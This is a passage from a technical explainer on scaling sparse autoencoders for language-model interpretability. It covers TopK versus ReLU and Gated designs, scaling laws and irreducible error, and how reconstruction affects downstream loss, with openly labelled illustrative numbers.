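Gao and colleagues say they are "less confident" in their GPT-4 runs of the competing designs than in their GPT-2 runs, though the results agree. They also trained the GPT-4 baselines somewhat differently, following Anthropic in phasing in the L1 penalty instead of resampling, and in leaving the lengths of the decoder vectors unconstrained. The GPT-2 downstream-loss results are the stronger evidence for TopK, and TopK's advantage over ReLU is much better supported than any ranking of TopK and Gated.

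### Re-optimising the latent values

Shrinkage is the obvious explanation for ReLU's higher error, and Gao and colleagues tested it with a procedure called refinement. They ran a trained encoder on each activation and recorded which latents were active. Keeping those latents and the decoder fixed, they then searched for the positive latent values that gave the lowest squared error. If an autoencoder chooses the right latents but sets their values too low, refinement will raise the values and improve the reconstruction.

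In the five-latent example, the L1 autoencoder activates the same two latents as TopK, but with values of 0.40 and 0.08. Re-optimising these values during refinement restores them to 0.80 and 0.48 and reduces the error from 0.45 to 0.13, the same as TopK's.

In the real autoencoders, refinement tended to raise the values in ReLU autoencoders, as the shrinkage theory predicts. In TopK autoencoders, the values changed less and rose about as often as they fell. Both kinds improved noticeably in reconstruction error and downstream loss, but refined ReLU autoencoders still did worse than TopK ones.

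Refinement is a fairly demanding test of the shrinkage explanation because it gave each latent its ideal value separately on every token, which no encoder could be expected to match. The rest of the gap must come from the decoder's directions and the choice of active latents, which refinement held fixed.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about Gated autoencoders two months earlier. They froze a standard autoencoder trained on a one-layer model and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of Gated's improvement, so they concluded that Gated training helps mainly by finding better encoder and decoder directions. An L1 penalty can affect which directions an autoencoder learns during training, and correcting the values afterwards can't undo that.

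Weakly active latents may also account for some of the gap. L0 counts a latent with a value of 0.01 the same as one with a value of 10, and a ReLU autoencoder has no threshold to remove the weaker one. In the June 2024 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a light L1 penalty and then discarding its weakest latents sometimes worked better than training it to the same L0 with a heavier penalty. Refinement couldn't correct for this because it kept every active latent in the set.

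Dead latents don't explain the difference, since the baselines had no more of them than the TopK autoencoders.

### Changing the sparsity after training

TopK fixes k during training, but users might be able to adjust it later, with a small k for a quick summary of an activation and a larger one for more detail. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with one value of k and ran it with another, k′, to test whether it had learned a progressive code, in which each additional piece of information improves the reconstruction. Some image formats work this way, so a partly downloaded photograph is blurry but complete.

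When a TopK autoencoder used fewer latents than the k it was trained with, its reconstruction was rougher but still reasonable. Using slightly more than k improved the reconstruction, as Makhzani and Frey had found in 2013. Beyond that, each increase made the error substantially worse, though downstream loss suffered less. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a form of overfitting to k.

A two-latent example shows how extra latents can worsen reconstruction. Suppose latents A and B have unit-length directions with a dot product of 0.8, and the activation equals A's direction. If the encoder uses the same directions, A scores 1 and B scores 0.8. When k = 1, TopK keeps only A and the reconstruction is perfect. When k′ = 2, the decoder also adds 0.8 times B's direction, and the squared error rises from 0 to 0.64. Training with k = 1 never penalised B's high score, because B wasn't part of the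 reconstruction. A large dictionary has many overlapping directions, and the scores just below the cut-off are usually well above zero, so this effect probably causes much of the added error.

The remedy is to include the larger setting in the loss. Multi-TopK adds up the reconstruction errors for more than one value of k, for example:

L(k) + L(4k)/8

With k = 32, the autoencoder reconstructs each activation once from its top 32 latents and once from its top 128, and the second error counts for an eighth as much. Gao and colleagues found that this was enough to give a progressive code at every k′, though reconstruction at k itself is slightly worse than with ordinary TopK.

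A ReLU autoencoder's reconstructions improve as latents are added from strongest to weakest, until every latent with a positive value is in use.

After training, users can replace an autoencoder's activation function with a JumpReLU that has a single fixed threshold, so that the number of active latents varies from token to token. For autoencoders trained with TopK, this worked as well as a fixed number of latents when the average stayed below the training k. Above that, JumpReLU did worse than TopK with the same average number of latents. For autoencoders trained with Multi-TopK, the two methods gave nearly the same error at every average number of latents, and for those trained with ReLU they gave the same error.

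That result is useful because under TopK a latent's value depends on all the others, so a program has to score the whole dictionary to know whether one latent is active. With a fixed threshold, it can check that latent alone, which would save a great deal of computation when monitoring a handful of latents in a running model. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of 256 dictionaries for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, applies the same idea. Its developers trained the autoencoders with a modified TopK, then converted them to JumpReLU.

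Gao and colleagues didn't report testing the 16-million-latent autoencoder with values of k other than the one used in training, so whether it works well at those values is unknown.

### Whether the newer designs give more interpretable latents

Plots of error against L0 are biased in favor of TopK, because TopK sets L0 directly while an L1 penalty controls it only indirectly. TopK could therefore look better on these plots without finding more meaningful latents. Anthropic raised this concern about the newer designs in general. Addressing it requires measuring whether people, or models standing in for people, can understand the latents.

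Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a small human study of Gated and standard autoencoders. Raters marked 342 latents from two models as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without being told which design each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This suggests that Gated latents are at least as interpretable as standard ones but doesn't establish that they are better.

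*Jumping Ahead*, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also compared TopK with Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, using Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Randomly chosen latents from all three were about equally interpretable, both to people and in automated tests. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders tended to have more latents that activated on over 10% of tokens than Gated ones did, though these made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80. JumpReLU's very frequent latents were harder to interpret, which fits what Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic had found for TopK in a preliminary note that June.

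In August 2024, Anthropic published a broader test of six designs. The researchers used a medium-sized model and a standard dictionary of about 260,000 latents, trained on 400 million tokens. They combined the main change from each design with their own usual settings. This kept the comparison even, but it may have put designs that needed different settings at a disadvantage.

Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, evaluated the latents using two tasks. In one, it was given text that strongly activated each of two latents and had to identify which latent another text would activate. In the other, it was given two sentences that were as similar as possible except that only one involved a particular concept, such as photosynthesis or keeping a secret. A latent had activated on just one of the sentences, and Haiku had to identify which one from other examples of that latent's behaviour. Both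 tasks are hard if a latent responds to an unpredictable mixture of things.

The newer designs achieved better trade-offs between reconstruction error and these scores than the plain autoencoder did, which is evidence against the worry that they only improve L0. This evidence is not fully independent, because Anthropic had chosen its metrics partly because they improved when the training loss of plain autoencoders improved, assuming that lower loss generally means better latents.

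The differences among the newer designs were too small for the tests to resolve, and the conclusions are about those designs as a group, so they don't show that TopK beats its closest rivals. One of the six was an earlier Anthropic idea, a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for large values and so puts less pressure on strong latents. It had previously produced many uninterpretable latents that were active much of the time, but it no longer produced more of them than the other designs. Anthropic describes the outside proposals, in terms that fit TopK, as fixes for shrinkage that in some cases also remove weakly active latents.

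Anthropic suggested choosing among the activation functions on practical grounds, such as ease of use and reliability at larger scale. TopK is easy to use, but the August test is less informative about its reliability at larger scale. The test used 400 million training tokens, 1% of the number OpenAI used for the 16-million-latent dictionary, which was also about 60 times as large.

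## Scaling laws fitted to the training runs

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or the compute used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to a series of small training runs and use it to plan runs that are too expensive to repeat. Gao and colleagues used scaling laws to estimate how low the error of their TopK autoencoders can go in two cases. L(C) is the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute C, when the researchers can choose both the number of latents and the length of training. L(N) is the lowest error for a fixed number of latents N, when training continues until the error stops improving.

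### The best error for a fixed compute budget

L(C) follows a method from language model training that Anthropic had applied to sparse autoencoders two months before OpenAI's release. In Anthropic's setup, the computation needed was proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so every budget had a best split between a bigger dictionary and a longer run. OpenAI's fit for GPT-4 is:

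L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here L is normalized MSE, and C is the compute used to train the autoencoder as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. Some text copies of the paper are missing the minus sign in the exponent, but only a negative exponent fits the plotted errors of about 0.2 to 0.6. The formula gives 0.41 at C = 10⁻⁹ and 0.24 at C = 10⁻⁵. With a positive exponent, it would give 0.10 and 0.11, so error would rise with compute.

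The exponent is small, so the error falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times as much compute removes about 18% of the error above 0.09, and halving that part takes nearly 4,000 times as much. The smallest autoencoders didn't follow the trend.

Gao and colleagues call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders because people train an autoencoder for its latents, and the reconstruction is only a means of getting them. A language model's loss measures how good its predictions are, and those are usually what people train it for.

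Comparing errors between dictionaries of different sizes is also unfair, because a bigger dictionary can convey more information with the same number of active latents. At k = 32, the choice of which latents are active can carry up to about 426 bits in a dictionary of 131,072 latents and about 650 bits in one of 16 million. The bigger dictionary could therefore have a lower error even if its latents were no more meaningful. L(C) relies on this comparison to choose the dictionary size. For L(N), the researchers choose the size first, but comparing two points on the curve raises the same problem.

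### Training to convergence

L(N) is the lowest error that OpenAI's method can reach at each dictionary size, regardless of how much compute it uses. Gao and colleagues suggest that a practical run should stop somewhere between the L(C) and L(N) budgets.

The number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 small, where n is the number of latents. Doubling the number of latents on GPT-4 therefore takes about 57% more tokens. Gao and colleagues describe the individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse set of learning rates and the learning rate affects how long convergence takes. In one set of runs with 2,048 to 65,536 latents, convergence took from 0.6 billion to 7.9 billion tokens.

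The highest learning rate that converged was proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents, so quadrupling the number of latents halved that rate. The best learning rate for L(N) was about a quarter of the best rate for L(C).

Gao and colleagues point out that the token trend can't continue forever, because the number of tokens each latent learns from would eventually approach zero. If the dictionary grows by a factor of 1,000 and the training data by only 1,000^0.65, or about 89, the average latent is active on about one-eleventh as many training tokens.

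More recent work suggests that the number of unique tokens needed grows faster than n^0.65. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries with an average of 32 active latents on a middle layer of the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how much of the data was repeated. In their longest runs, 20 million unique activations were enough to come close to the best result with about 16,000 latents, while 160 million were needed with about 128,000, so the unique data needed grew in proportion to the number of latents.

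If that proportion held at 16 million latents, the dictionary would need about 20 billion unique activations, or half the number of tokens OpenAI used. The comparison is rough because the subject model is different, and because Koriagin and colleagues measured when more unique activations stopped helping within a fixed training budget, not when training converged.

### The joint law for size and sparsity

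Since the error depends on both the number of latents and the number active on each token, Gao and colleagues also fitted a law for the two together. It describes autoencoders trained to convergence on GPT-4:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The logarithms are natural. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second, called the irreducible loss, doesn't depend on n.

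| Constant | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| α | −0.50 | Sets the overall level of the first term |
| β_k | 0.26 | Raises the error as k increases, but γ outweighs it in any dictionary of more than about 500 latents |
| β_n | −0.017 | Lowers the error slightly as n increases |
| γ | −0.042 | Makes extra latents more useful when k is larger |
| ζ | −1.32 | Sets the overall level of the irreducible term |
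| η | −0.085 | Lowers the irreducible term slowly as k increases |

For any fixed k, the first term is a power law in n with exponent −(0.017 + 0.042 log k), which is about −0.16 at k = 32 and −0.22 at k = 128. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes about 11% of the reducible error at k = 32 and 14% at k = 128.

As an example, take n = 131,072 and k = 32, whose natural logs are 11.78 and 3.47. The exponent in the first term is −0.500 + 0.901 − 0.200 − 1.715 = −1.514, so the term is about 0.22. The exponent in the second is −1.320 − 0.295 = −1.615, which gives about 0.20. Their sum is 0.42. The same calculation for k = 128 gives 0.34:

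| At n = 131,072 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible error | 0.220 | 0.159 |
| Irreducible error | 0.199 | 0.177 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Irreducible share | 47% | 53% |

About half the error at this size would therefore remain however large the dictionary became. But the irreducible term is an extrapolation, not a measured property of GPT-4, and OpenAI's two fits give different values for it. L(C) levels off at 0.09, while the joint law levels off at 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.16 for k = 512.

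The joint law also applies only when k is small compared with the activation's dimension d. Any vector of d numbers can be written as a weighted sum of d independent directions, so reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. In GPT-2 small, where d = 768, reconstruction error at k = 512 depended much less on dictionary size than at smaller k, and many latents became active on a large share of tokens.

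### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. The smallest used roughly a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. With k fixed at 32, larger subject models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The scaling exponent was also worse for larger models, so each doubling of the dictionary reduced error less.

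One explanation is that more capable models represent more features. Another is that larger models normally have wider activations, so the same 32 active latents have to reconstruct more dimensions. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it used the same k for every model. Either way, a dictionary size that works well for one model will probably be too small for its successor.

### What a much larger dictionary would cost

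Because the encoder scores the whole dictionary, the computation per token is roughly proportional to n. If the number of tokens grows as n^0.65, the total computation needed for convergence grows as n^1.65. A dictionary a thousand times as large as OpenAI's would have 16 billion latents and need about 89 times as many tokens and 89,000 times as much computation. The table applies the same calculation to other sizes and adds the errors from the joint law:

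| Latents | Tokens to convergence | Computation | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1× | 1× | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 15× | 920× | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 16 billion | 89× | 89,000× | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 1 trillion | 1,300× | 82 million× | 0.22 | 0.18 |

These values are illustrations rather than forecasts. OpenAI's plot of the joint law covers dictionaries of roughly ten thousand to a few hundred thousand latents, so even the first row is a long extrapolation. That row also doesn't describe the actual 16-million-latent autoencoder, which OpenAI stopped training before it converged. Gao and colleagues couldn't include it in the L(N) series but plotted its best checkpoint for comparison.

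In its announcement, OpenAI said that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take "billions or trillions of features". It gave no calculation. Lowering reconstruction error is by itself a poor reason to build a dictionary that large, because at k = 128, almost 90% of the error remaining at 1 billion latents would be irreducible.

A better reason to train a larger dictionary on more data is to find rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet learned concepts roughly in order of how often they occur in text, so finding rarer ones takes a larger dictionary. It also takes more data, since Koriagin and colleagues note that if tokens are independent, a feature that occurs with probability p is missing from a sample of U tokens with probability (1 − p)^U. A feature that appears on one token in 40 billion would have a 37% chance of never occurring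 in a training set of 40 billion tokens.

OpenAI's recipe would also need changes at that scale. With k = 32, the average latent in a dictionary of more than 320 million latents would activate less than once in 10 million tokens, so a working latent for a rare concept could count as dead. To reduce the compute required, Gao and colleagues suggest combining autoencoders with mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only part of a network.

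### Why the error levels off

Adding a constant for irreducible loss substantially improved the fit of both L(C) and L(N). Language models have an irreducible loss because nobody can predict text perfectly, but Gao and colleagues did not expect one for autoencoders, since a large enough dictionary could reconstruct any activation.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" proposes that activations contain a spectrum of components, from highly structured to completely random. A dictionary can learn the structured components because they repeat, but random noise has no recurring directions, so each new latent does little to reconstruct it.

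OpenAI trained autoencoders with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors as wide as GPT-2 small's activations to test how reconstruction error scales on noise. The error fell as n^−0.04, where n is the number of latents, compared with about n^−0.26 for the real activations. At those rates, increasing the number of latents a thousandfold would remove about 83% of the error on real activations but only 24% on noise.

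A noise-like component would therefore look almost constant over the range of sizes that researchers can practically train. The "irreducible" loss would still shrink with a larger dictionary, but extremely slowly. The experiment shows that noise could make the curve level off, but not whether GPT-4's activations contain such noise. Gao and colleagues say they don't fully understand the irreducible term.

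Koriagin and colleagues found a similar limit on Llama-3.1-8B. Their fitted law levels off at 76% explained variance, or a normalized MSE of about 0.24. The best dictionary they trained explained 72%. This suggests the levelling off isn't peculiar to GPT-4, though their ceiling is also an extrapolation.

### What the remaining error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) started from OpenAI's constant term and studied the reconstruction error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 models. For each dictionary, they fitted a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation. They called the part this map could predict linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

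The linear maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. Part of the linearly predictable error probably comes from features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. A missing feature leaves an error along a fixed direction, and a linear map can often estimate the feature's strength from the activation. This part should shrink as the dictionary learns more features.

That matches results from the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, where larger dictionaries had less linear error at a fixed L0 but about the same nonlinear error. The nonlinear error fell somewhat in the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined. If the middle-layer trend continues, the nonlinear error alone would keep the total error above zero.

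The nonlinear part of the error was also harder to decompose. New autoencoders trained on each part separately left 59% of the variance in the nonlinear error unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. The latents from the nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. A slower, more careful search for the best active latents reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause of the nonlinear error.

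Adding the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction improved the language model's predictions about as much as expected from its size, so the error seems to contain information that the model uses rather than meaningless noise. A larger dictionary of the same kind might never capture that information.

### Features with more than one dimension

A standard dictionary gives each feature a single direction, but some features may occupy a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. For example, a model might arrange the days of the week around a circle. An autoencoder can approximate the circle by placing many latents around it, each covering a short arc. If the directions are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and only one latent is active at a time, the average squared error is about 0.18 with four latents, 0.05 with eight and 0.013 with sixteen. Adding latents reduces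 the error even though they all describe the same feature.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out how this could affect scaling. It starts with simple features that are either present or absent and need only one latent each. The best use of N latents is then to cover the N most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+a), the total frequency of the features left out is proportional to N^−a. The error therefore follows a power law, with each new latent covering a rarer feature than the last.

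Suppose every feature is a manifold, and the error on each one falls as n^−b, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If a is smaller than b, the number of features found still grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If b is smaller than a, adding latents to common features remains worthwhile as the dictionary grows, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, a thousandfold larger dictionary would find only about 126 times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

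The total error follows a power law with the smaller of the two exponents whether the dictionary keeps finding new features or mostly subdivides old ones. OpenAI's smooth curves are therefore compatible with either.

Michaud and colleagues couldn't determine which case applies to real dictionaries. When they trained autoencoders on points from hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, b was only about 0.05, which makes the bad case plausible. But when they also let the points vary in distance from the centre, as features of varying strength would, the autoencoders used about two latents per dimension and gained little from additional ones. They consider this setting more realistic, and the result probably the best argument that manifolds don't cause serious trouble. The dictionaries they checked for Gemma 2 also had few latents with nearly identical directions, though finely subdivided manifolds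 should produce many.

Curvature could also help explain the irreducible term, since a few straight directions fit a curved surface imperfectly. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Geometric Wall* by fitting scaling laws to 844 public dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The exponent for dictionary size varied from layer to layer, and the geometry of the activations predicted it better than depth did. On 150 artificial manifolds, the number of dimensions governed how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature governed how much remained at the largest size.

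There is less evidence about the irreducible term in real models. Most Gemma 2 layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, too few to estimate where the error levels off. In the few layers with more sizes, the estimates followed the pattern from the artificial data. The variation between layers is better established, so the constants OpenAI fitted at one layer of GPT-4 probably don't apply to other layers.

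### Lower error and better latents

Scaling laws describe only how well an autoencoder reconstructs its input. Anthropic warned in April 2024 that the relationship between an autoencoder's loss and the usefulness of its latents was imperfect and might break down at a large enough scale.

Koriagin and colleagues found that reconstruction improved and then levelled off as they added unique training data, but feature absorption got worse in their dictionaries of about 32,000 and 64,000 latents. Absorption happens when a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples of that concept because a more specific latent activates instead. Scores on a test of how well small groups of latents identify labelled concepts hardly changed.

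*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) found a larger gap on artificial data with known true features. Some features occurred only together with others, which makes them hard to separate. In 200 training runs, the autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of true features. The typical cosine similarity between a learned direction and the closest true feature was 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required for a match.

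Those autoencoders used a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, and they activated about ten latents for every true feature present. A strict limit on k would have prevented that, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's design. The runs also covered only 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings.

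## Tests that change the model's activations

Reconstruction error weights every direction in activation space equally, but some directions affect a language model's predictions more than others. A small error along a direction that later layers rely on can ruin a prediction, while a larger error elsewhere may make no difference. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested how their autoencoders affect the model's predictions.

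### Replacing an activation with its reconstruction

The model runs normally up to the autoencoder's layer. The researchers then replace the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the remaining layers on it. If the autoencoder has missed something those layers use, the predictions get worse.

The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Even the unmodified model has some loss, so Gao and colleagues report only the increase:

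added cross-entropy = loss with the reconstruction − loss with the original activation

They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's predictions before and after the replacement for every token it could have chosen:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t))

Here P(t) is the original probability of token t, and Q(t) is its probability with the reconstruction. The divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical.

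Added cross-entropy and KL divergence can disagree on a single token. Suppose a text begins "She poured the", and the original model gives "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.4 and "concrete" 0.1. With the reconstruction, "tea" stays at 0.5, but "coffee" drops to 0.1 and "concrete" rises to 0.4. If the next word is "tea", the added cross-entropy is zero because the probability of "tea" hasn't changed. The KL divergence is 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42, because it also includes the changes to "coffee" and "concrete".

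When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the dictionary and kept the number of active latents fixed, both measures followed a clean power law in reconstruction error, so each halving of the error reduced the damage by the same proportion. In their GPT-4 comparison at 128 active latents, normalized errors of about 0.4 to 0.6 corresponded to an added loss of roughly 0.4 to 1 nat.

Reconstruction error is a reasonable guide to downstream loss within one family of autoencoders, but not across designs, since TopK autoencoders raised that loss less than other designs did at the same error. According to the June 2024 version of the paper, changing k after training can also break the relationship between error and loss.

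### Why one dictionary scores both 98.2% and 10%

An added loss of, say, 0.2 nats is hard to judge by itself. Earlier researchers compared it with the damage from setting the activation to zero, and reported the share of that damage that the reconstruction avoids:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

On this measure, OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder scores 98.2%. Gao and colleagues give that figure in a footnote and prefer to express the loss in terms of compute. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations, GPT-4's loss equals that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

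OpenAI hasn't published the losses behind either figure, so the losses below are invented to show how both figures can be true. In this example, a model trained with a fraction C of GPT-4's compute has a loss of 1.5 + 0.5 × C^(−0.1335).

| Model | Invented loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, unmodified | 2.00 | 100% |
| GPT-4 with reconstructions | 2.18 | 98.2% |
| Model trained with 10% of the compute | 2.18 | 98.2% |
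| Model trained with 1% of the compute | 2.42 | 95.8% |
| Model trained with 0.1% of the compute | 2.76 | 92.4% |
| GPT-4 with activations set to zero | 12.00 | 0% |

The older measure is lenient because its baseline is so bad. Zeroing the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 removes nearly everything the earlier layers computed. In the example, the resulting loss of 12 is slightly worse than the 11.5 from guessing at random among 100,000 tokens. Even a language model trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute would score over 92% against that baseline.

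Zeroing is a more sensible baseline for a single component, such as the neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied, because it leaves the rest of the residual stream in place. Researchers also use it for the residual stream itself. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), for example, reports loss recovered alongside the added cross-entropy.

### What the compute comparison leaves out

The 10% figure is a much better indication of how much the dictionary misses, but it depends on the curve that relates compute to loss. Loss falls more slowly as models improve, so the same added loss corresponds to a larger cut in compute for a stronger model. On the invented curve, adding 0.18 nats to GPT-4's loss is like cutting its compute to 10%, while adding the same amount to the loss of a model trained with 1% of GPT-4's compute is like cutting that model's compute to about 25%. A dictionary for a weaker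 model could therefore get a better score while adding just as much loss.

The comparison also doesn't show which abilities suffer. OpenAI's announcement describes the result as "performance equivalent to a model trained with roughly 10x less compute", but the paper compares only average prediction loss. A smaller model and a degraded GPT-4 could have the same average loss and still make quite different mistakes.

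In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) tested three Gemma 2 models, which are smaller and open, with and without a sparse autoencoder inserted. They used benchmarks including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, with dictionary | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, with dictionary |
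|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 55.0 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

The 9B model lost twice as many points on MMLU as on HellaSwag, while the 27B model lost more than three times as many on HellaSwag as on MMLU. Either pattern would be hard to guess from an average loss, and OpenAI published no breakdown by benchmark for GPT-4.

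The damage is probably also uneven across texts. Engels and colleagues found that large and small dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same contexts poorly. In the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 dictionaries they studied, a linear function of the activation could predict 70% to 95% of the token-to-token variation in the size of the error. If GPT-4's dictionary behaves similarly, the damage is slight for some kinds of text and much greater than the average for others. A test on 64-token passages also can't show whether GPT-4 could still follow a long document.

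The 10% figure is for a dictionary at a single layer. Tracing a computation through a model may require dictionaries at several layers, and their errors compound. When Chen and colleagues inserted three dictionaries into Llama-3.1-8B at once, the model's loss was 3.55 nats, and with seven it was 7.83.

### Reconstruction errors and random errors

In March 2024, three months before OpenAI's release, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. He called the reconstruction errors "pathological" because they seemed to alter activations in the ways that the model was most sensitive to.

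Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test and got the same result, but questioned the random baseline. Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random step therefore goes mostly in directions the model seldom uses, and has little effect on its output.

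A fairer comparison needs random steps that resemble real variation. One earlier attempt moved each activation towards another activation, but that step includes subtracting the original, which removes information the model needs. Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled it to the right length, and added it to the original. They used both real activations and artificial ones with the same pattern of variation.

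Compared with these baselines, the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6, they had nearly the same effect as the artificial baseline, though the match varied considerably from layer to layer. The layer-by-layer comparison used another researcher's GPT-2 dictionaries, not OpenAI's.

This explains most of what was puzzling about the reconstruction errors, but it doesn't make them less damaging. They still lie in directions that affect the model's output, as one would expect if they consist partly of real features that the dictionary missed or measured badly.

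Some evidence also suggests that the relationships between latents matter. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes tests of artificial activations assembled from latents. When a real activation is changed, GPT-2's output stays almost flat until the change is large enough. The artificial activations lacked these plateaus, even when the researchers matched some statistical and geometric properties of real combinations of latents. The study concludes that GPT-2's activations are not just "bags of SAE latents".

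### Reducing the damage

In 2025, two groups of experiments showed that researchers can remove a good part of the added loss with little compute. Chen and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed and adapted the language model to it. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes each of the model's weight matrices and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. They trained the adapters to make the model's predictions with the autoencoder inserted match those of the original model.

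Training this adaptation on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap for a range of Gemma 2 dictionaries. Adapting only the layer immediately after the autoencoder gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers. Still, the loss got worse on 37% of tokens. With seven dictionaries in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

The drawback is that researchers are then studying a slightly different model. Chen and colleagues reply that, with the autoencoder inserted, the adapted model's predictions and later activations are closer to the original's than the unadapted model's are. That is a good answer for researchers who have to run the model on reconstructions anyway, but it's less satisfying for those who want to know how the original model works, because the adapters may be compensating for things the autoencoder never captured.

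Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, adjusted the autoencoder instead. He trained it in the usual way, then trained it on reconstruction error and KL divergence together for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the loss gap by 20% to 50%. Adapters placed after the autoencoder also helped, but added little to this fine-tuning. A rank-2 adapter on the autoencoder's own weights gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning.

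Karvonen concludes that autoencoders trained only on reconstruction error share a simple, easily corrected flaw. OpenAI trained its dictionary this way, so the 10% figure may exaggerate how much information the latents are missing. With the invented losses above, halving the added loss would raise the equivalent compute from 10% to about 29%. Nobody has reported trying the correction on the GPT-4 dictionary.

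A lower downstream loss doesn't guarantee better latents. Karvonen's fine-tuned TopK autoencoders improved on some tests of latent quality and got worse on others. Autoencoders trained with the KL term from the start reached similar losses to the fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on several of those tests, possibly because they learned different features that happen to produce the right predictions.

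The remaining error also causes trouble for researchers who trace how latents influence one another. They often include the error as an extra item in the diagram, and Karvonen notes that it is frequently among the most important contributors to the result. The explanation can then depend heavily on something nobody has interpreted.

### Removing one latent at a time

Downstream loss tests the reconstruction as a whole, so it can't show whether individual latents correspond to real features. Good reconstruction doesn't show this either. In tests on artificial data with 3,200 known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three newer designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the simplest test, but only 43% in a harder one.

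Gao and colleagues tested how single latents affect GPT-2 small's output. They set each latent at one token to zero in turn and recorded how the model's logits changed at 16 token positions, starting with that token. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary.

At each position they subtracted the median change, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They then joined all the changes into one long vector and calculated:

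(L1/L2)² / (V·T)

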